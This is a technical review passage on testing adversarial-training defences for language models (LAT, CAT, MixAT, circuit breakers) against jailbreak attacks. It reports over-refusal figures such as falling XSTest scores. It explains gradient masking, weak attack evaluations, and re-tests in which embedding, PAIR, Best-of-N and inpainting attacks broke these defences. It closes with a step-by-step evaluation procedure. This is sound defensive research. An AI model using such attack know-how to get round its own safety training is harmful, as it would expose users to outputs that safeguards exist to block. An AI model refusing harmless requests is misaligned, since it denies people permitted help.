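Sheshadri and colleagues tested for exaggerated refusals using harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones. The original model answered every one, so the set was probably too easy to show much. XSTest prompts sound more dangerous, and the trained model answered a third fewer of them than the original. The embedding-space method CAT shows the same gap between tests. Its MMLU score in Hu and colleagues' comparison was 0.637 against the original's 0.638, but its XSTest figure fell to 46.4%.

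XSTest loses its value as a test once developers train on it. Hu and colleagues set aside the 67.2% XSTest score of circuit breakers, a rival defence, because the defence's training data included the test. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* also trains its models on XSTest, so their scores on it would have the same problem.

The figures for Llama-2-7B are much worse and less certain. Le and colleagues report that LAT cut the model's score on harmless requests from 0.78 to 0.13 and its MT-Bench score from 0.632 to 0.189. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 0.586 on MT-Bench after LAT on the same base model. They scored only the first turn of each conversation, but the gap remains on that measure, where Le and colleagues' score was 0.238. The difference may come from how each group trained or prompted the model. So LAT can ruin a model, but the Llama-2 result doesn't show that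 it usually does.

Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that a large loss in mathematics is avoidable. Their LAT version of Llama-3-8B lost 2 points on the average of three tests, including GSM8K. A 30-point fall on GSM8K would have lowered that average by about 10 points unless the other two scores had risen.

The newest figures on refusals come from OR-Bench's hardest prompts, where Le and colleagues' LAT model refused 99.6% and their own method 97.3%. Both rates are too close to 100% to rank the two methods. Their method kept almost all of the GSM8K score on both models. On Llama-2, though, it reduced GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%, so there it kept its utility partly by giving up most of the robustness.

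## Whether measured robustness is real or a failure of the attack

A low attack success rate can mean that the model withstands the attack or that the attack searches badly. A developer who picks the budget by a sweep can't tell from the score which is true. Suppose training at a large budget stops GCG from making progress but doesn't remove the harmful behaviour. The sweep would show a gain in robustness, and the developer would choose that budget.

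### Gradient masking in image classifiers

This problem first appeared in research on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference that year. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although harmful perturbations still exist. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation size each defence claimed to withstand.

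Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer that the mercury has or hasn't passed. The encoding changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow. Its developers built a substitute attack, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Athalye's team kept the encoding in the forward pass but computed gradients through a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that ordinary adversarial training reaches without the encoding, because the network had trained against a weak attack and learned little resistance to others.

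The developers' own results suggested that their attack was failing. Images made to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attack with access to the network's internals reduced it only to 80%. The second attack had more information, so it should have been at least as strong.

PixelDefend, another of the seven, used a generative model to replace each incoming image with a more typical one nearby. Its developers dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole procedure, since gradients vanish over so many network evaluations, and reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead, and accuracy fell to 9%. A plausibility constraint on a latent adversary might cause the same vanishing gradients if each perturbation had to pass through a 20-step correction like that of Luo and colleagues. Training would then look successful because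 the adversary had become weak. This is a conjecture, since Luo and colleagues did not use their correction in adversarial training.

Adversarial training does not have to mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the results of Mądry and colleagues, who trained against a strong attack and checked for every sign of masking in the table below. The last column shows what changes when the attack targets a language model's activations.

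| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | With a latent adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it | No change |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | The attacker with gradients knows more | Suspicious only if both attacks search the same set of changes |
| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses | The gradient should lead there faster | Random directions rarely hit anything among 4,096 activations, so finding nothing proves little |
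| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger ball contains the smaller one | The steps must be long enough to use the larger budget |
| An unlimited budget does not reach 100% success | A bad output is always within reach | Applies most directly, because Jermyn's Surgeon always wins |

### A use for the unlimited adversary

An unrestricted adversary's strength makes it poor for training but good for testing the attack. If it can't force a bad output, the search is broken. The test also takes little computation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports an unlimited embedding attack on Llama-2-7B-chat that made the model begin a compliant reply to every harmful request in the test set, after fewer than nine forward and backward passes on average.

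Xhonneux and colleagues ran this check on their own models. Within the training budget, the adversarially trained models resisted the attack better than the originals. With no limit on the perturbation size, the attack's loss fell to zero on every model, and they concluded that masked gradients were not a problem.

The check rules out the worst kind of masking, but an attack that succeeds far from the prompt may still miss a bad state close to it. If a model's gradients were misleading only in a small region around each prompt, an unlimited attack could leave that region and succeed, while an attack within the budget would get stuck. The loss also measures only how likely the model is to begin with a chosen phrase, such as an agreement to help, and a model can produce that phrase and then continue with nonsense.

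### Flat losses

A gradient-based attack can't make progress where the loss is flat. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of image classifiers for voting, found this problem in networks whose outputs had reached full confidence. Their gradients rounded to zero, which made the networks look robust. A different attack loss overcame the problem. On another network, the attack's success did not rise steadily with the budget, which is one of the warning signs that an attack is failing.

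LAT could produce the same effect by making a model very sure of its refusals. For a loss on the answer token $y$, the gradient with respect to the logit $z_k$ of token $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = P(k) - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the answer token and 0 for all others. Suppose the first token of a refusal leads a compliant one by 18 logits. An untargeted adversary raises the loss on the refusal, and its gradient along the compliant token's logit is $P(k) \approx e^{-18}$, or about 0.000000015. PGD rescales its steps, so a tiny gradient does no harm by itself. But one common 16-bit number format can't represent a positive number below about 0.00000006, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

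A targeted adversary lowers the loss on the compliant token instead. Its gradient is $P(\tilde{y}) - 1$, which stays close to −1 however sure the model is of refusing, so it does not vanish. Flat losses are therefore mainly a concern for untargeted LAT, where they are still only a conjecture. Xhonneux and colleagues used a targeted attack in their check, so it does not show whether flat losses occur in untargeted LAT.

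### Training against a single step

Attack steps take up most of the computation in LAT, so developers have a reason to use fewer. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced their ten steps with a single step as long as the whole budget. GCG's success rate on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. With 40 test requests, that is three successes against seven, so one step did about as well as ten. MMLU fell by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 points with ten.

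A model trained against a single-step attack may learn to resist only that attack. Suppose that a push of length $s$ along the gradient raises the harmful token's logit by $4s - s^2$, and that the attack succeeds if the rise is at least 3. With a budget of 4, a single step goes to $s = 4$, where the rise is zero, and the attack fails. An attack that moves in steps of 0.5 reaches $s = 2$, where the rise is 4, and succeeds. Training against the single step does not penalise the failure at $s = 2$, and may even reward the model for bending the loss into this shape. Athalye and colleagues mention image defences that had learned to make their gradients point the wrong way.

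It is unclear whether this happens in language models. GCG was the only attack in the one-step test, and it also relies on gradients, so misleading gradients could weaken it too. A ten-step embedding attack and a text attack that doesn't use gradients would have been better checks.

Other shortcuts carry a similar risk. He et al. save computation by finding perturbations on a pruned copy of the model and applying them to the full one. Careless pruning made the attacks much weaker. Removing the 25% of feed-forward neurons that mattered least to the attack preserved most of the attack's strength and saved about 20% of the computation per training step. Their complete method still lost some robustness.

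### The circuit-breaker re-test

Circuit breakers try to stop a model in the middle of a harmful reply by disrupting its activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) started a reply with harmful text and found that the trained model's activations moved sharply away from the original model's, starting at about layer 10.

The paper also reported that unlimited embedding attacks succeeded on only 15.7% of requests for a Mistral model and 9.6% for Llama-3-8B. According to the last row of the table of warning signs, these figures should have raised doubts about the attack. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test with a few changes and no tuning.

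| Attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Several replies per request as well | 100% | 100% |

The original attack was very sensitive to its step size. It started from a row of filler characters, and after producing the target phrase, the model often repeated the filler. The judge then found nothing harmful, so the test counted a partly successful attack as a failure.

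The last row isn't directly comparable with the first two, because the re-test counted a request as broken if any of several replies was harmful. A model that gives a harmful reply 10% of the time would give at least one harmful reply in ten tries about 65% of the time. This is a fair measure against an attacker who can try again, and the jump from about 10% to about 50% doesn't depend on it. Schwinn and Geisler also checked 20 successes and 20 failures by hand and found one false success and three false failures, so the automatic judge was probably not inflating the result.

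The re-test does not show that circuit breakers mask gradients, because a poor optimiser and a poor starting point would explain the original figures just as well. It also doesn't show that the defence is useless against text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler describe unlimited embedding attacks as an unrealistically strong threat for models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

Schwinn and colleagues had warned a year earlier that language-model research would repeat the faulty evaluations of computer vision. One of their examples was a defence with a certified guarantee that uses a second model to check every stretch of a prompt for harmful instructions. They reworded a request so that no stretch looked harmful, and the model complied. The guarantee covered only attackers who left the harmful instruction in the prompt. Faulty evaluation has since spread to defences that protect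 training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had kept testing with the same attacks and settings while new defences changed the gradients those attacks relied on.

### The correlation of 0.99

The best-known evidence that robustness to continuous attacks predicts robustness to text attacks is a correlation in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the loss of an embedding attack with the loss of GCG on Gemma models they had trained with CAPO, and found $r = 0.99$ ($p = 0.0075$). They suggest that developers could save compute by testing with continuous attacks instead of text attacks.

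Their text does not state how many models the correlation covers, but $r$ and $p$ together determine the number. The test statistic for a correlation across $n$ models is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

For an $r$ of 0.99, $p$ is about 0.09 with three models, 0.001 with five and 0.00002 with seven. A $p$ of 0.0075 therefore fits only four models. With four models, the two-sided $p$ is exactly $1 - |r|$, so $r$ was 0.9925.

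With only four models, a rough 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.7 to almost 1. All four started from the same small model and went through the same kind of training. A single model trained at an extreme setting could produce most of the correlation.

The comparison would also not detect masked gradients, because both attacks use gradients and aim for the same harmful reply. If training made the gradients uninformative, both losses would rise together, and the correlation would be high even though neither score reflected real robustness.

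The connection is weaker for PAIR, which uses no gradients. The table lists attack success rates from the same paper before and after CAT training.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |

### Robustness to perturbed embeddings that does not reach text

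*MIXAT* (2025) measured this gap directly by reporting the share of requests on which at least one attack works, along with each attack's success rate. With its version of CAT on Llama-3-8B, direct requests never succeeded and GCG succeeded 7.5% of the time. PAIR succeeded 70% of the time, slightly more often than on the undefended model (67.5%).

The method that the paper proposes, MixAT, rewrites a harmful request $x$ persuasively and runs the embedding attack around the rewritten version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten requests, the adversary may use

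$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

which is a collection of balls around different texts instead of one ball around the original. Half of the training batches use the rewritten requests and the rest use plain ones. The table gives the share of 40 requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. The CAT and LAT models are ones that the experimenters trained themselves from public code.

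| Model | No defence | CAT | LAT | Rewritten text only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 52.5% and 97.5% (two versions) | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 75% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | not tested | 100% | 7.5% |

Neither rewritten text nor perturbing embeddings works well without the other. Using them in separate batches helped less than perturbing the rewritten text, leaving 22.5% of requests broken on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama. The attacks also had to change along with the model. When the experimenters prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of broken requests on Llama rose from 25% to 52.5%. The gains came with a drop in the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered, from 98% for the original model to 40% for MixAT's.

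LAT did better in one case, the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which let through 40% of requests. *MIXAT* could not reproduce that result with the public code, and found LAT hard to tune on Zephyr.

All of these methods did much worse in a newer re-test. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues added what they call an inpainting attack, which uses prompts written by their diffusion language model. They tested 100 requests on Llama-3-8B and counted a request as broken if any attack worked. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt.

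| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts, no adversary | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
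| Diffusion-written prompts with CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Without the inpainting column, the LAT model's average attack success rate would be about 6%, and the model would look almost fully robust. The choice of attacks matters as much in other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report an average of about 3% for MixAT on Llama-3-8B over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The CAT model in *MIXAT* also averages about 3% over those four kinds of attack, but PAIR breaks it 70% of the time.

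Inpainting rewrites the whole prompt, while GCG only adds a suffix, so the two attacks search different texts. Inpainting's 94% success rate against the LAT model, ten times GCG's, is therefore not direct evidence of gradient masking, even though inpainting uses none of that model's gradients. Hu and colleagues blame the training prompts instead, and their last two rows support them. Training on diffusion-written prompts without any adversary cut inpainting's success rate from 98% to 23%. Adding the same kind of embedding attack that CAT uses then defended against Best-of-N and most of GCG. If a broken search had been the problem, changing the prompts should not have helped this much.

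The model's robustness depended on which extra prompts it was trained on. It resisted 78% of inpainting attacks when trained on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each behaviour, but only 39% when trained on the 16 least effective, at the same level of compliance with harmless requests.

Another possible gap, though less well established, comes from training against only one style of harmful answer. Chen and colleagues point out that real jailbreaks elicit many kinds of harmful reply, including role-play, hypothetical scenarios and code. A targeted adversary that always aims at the same style may teach the model to avoid only that style. Fu and Wang's theorem is of little use for predicting such gaps, because it covers only linear transformers with continuous inputs.

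### A procedure for testing a trained model

Image researchers have had a checklist for testing defences since 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its steps as adapting attacks to the defence, using a varied set of attacks, and verifying that each has converged. AutoAttack, a standard set of four image attacks, automates much of this. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many models that had looked reliable did significantly worse under it. Evaluations of LAT could follow a similar sequence.

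1. Attack with no budget, at the embeddings and at each layer the adversary used in training. Nearly every request should yield a harmful reply. Read some of the replies, because a low loss may only mean that the model produced the target phrase. If this attack fails, repair it before interpreting any other score.
2. Return to the training budget and increase the number of steps until the loss stops improving, then restart from several random points. Compare the result with a one-step attack. If the one-step attack does better, the longer search is getting stuck. If the longer search does far better on a model that trained against one step, the model has probably overfitted to that step.
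3. Raise the budget from zero to well beyond the training value, with enough steps to reach the edge each time. Success should climb to 100%. A plateau below that, or a fall, points to a fault in the attack.
4. Attack layers and token positions that training left alone. He and colleagues found that a correction at the last token didn't protect a classifier, because attention carried the attack in from earlier tokens. A test that perturbed only the last token would have missed this.
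5. Find perturbations on the model as it was before LAT, and apply them unchanged to the trained model within the same budget. If they succeed where a search using the trained model's own gradients fails, the gradients are masked. This comparison is cleaner than one between GCG and inpainting because both attacks search the same ball.
6. Attack with text, using optimised suffixes, rewriting by another model, random variation, translation and changes of tense, as well as prompts from a generative model. Several of these should work without gradients. Include text that broke other models: inpainting prompts written against the ordinary Llama-3-8B transferred to five other models, among them the LAT and circuit-breaker versions, much better than GCG suffixes did.
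7. Score each request by the best attack against it, and sample several replies. *MIXAT* found that raising the randomness of the model's replies barely changed the average success rate but made at least one harmful reply in ten more likely.

The scoring rule in step 7 comes from Athalye and colleagues. If $s(a,x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on request $x$ and 0 otherwise, then over $n$ requests

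$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a s(a,x) \;\ge\; \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(a,x)$$

The left side is the success rate of an attacker who can try every attack on each request, and the right side is the success rate of the best single attack. If two attacks each break a different half of the requests, the left side is 100% and the right side is 50%.

Changing the test set-up can change an attack's success rate as much as changing the defence. On the same released LAT model, GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, 0% in *MIXAT* and 9% in tests by Hu and colleagues. PAIR succeeded 3.3%, 20% and 15% of the time in the same three sets of tests. The requests, judges and attack settings differed, so a developer comparing budgets should run the same fixed set of attacks on every model, including one trained with a budget of zero.

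What to change depends on which step fails. If gradients are masked, training needs a stronger search, with more steps or random starts, and raising ε would not fix the masking. If the model resists every perturbation within its budget but fails on rewritten prompts, it needs more varied training text. A larger ε is the obvious thing to try only if continuous attacks start to succeed just beyond the training budget and text attacks succeed too. Some continuous attack will always succeed, though. For example, the steering attack still worked 91% of the time on a LAT model.
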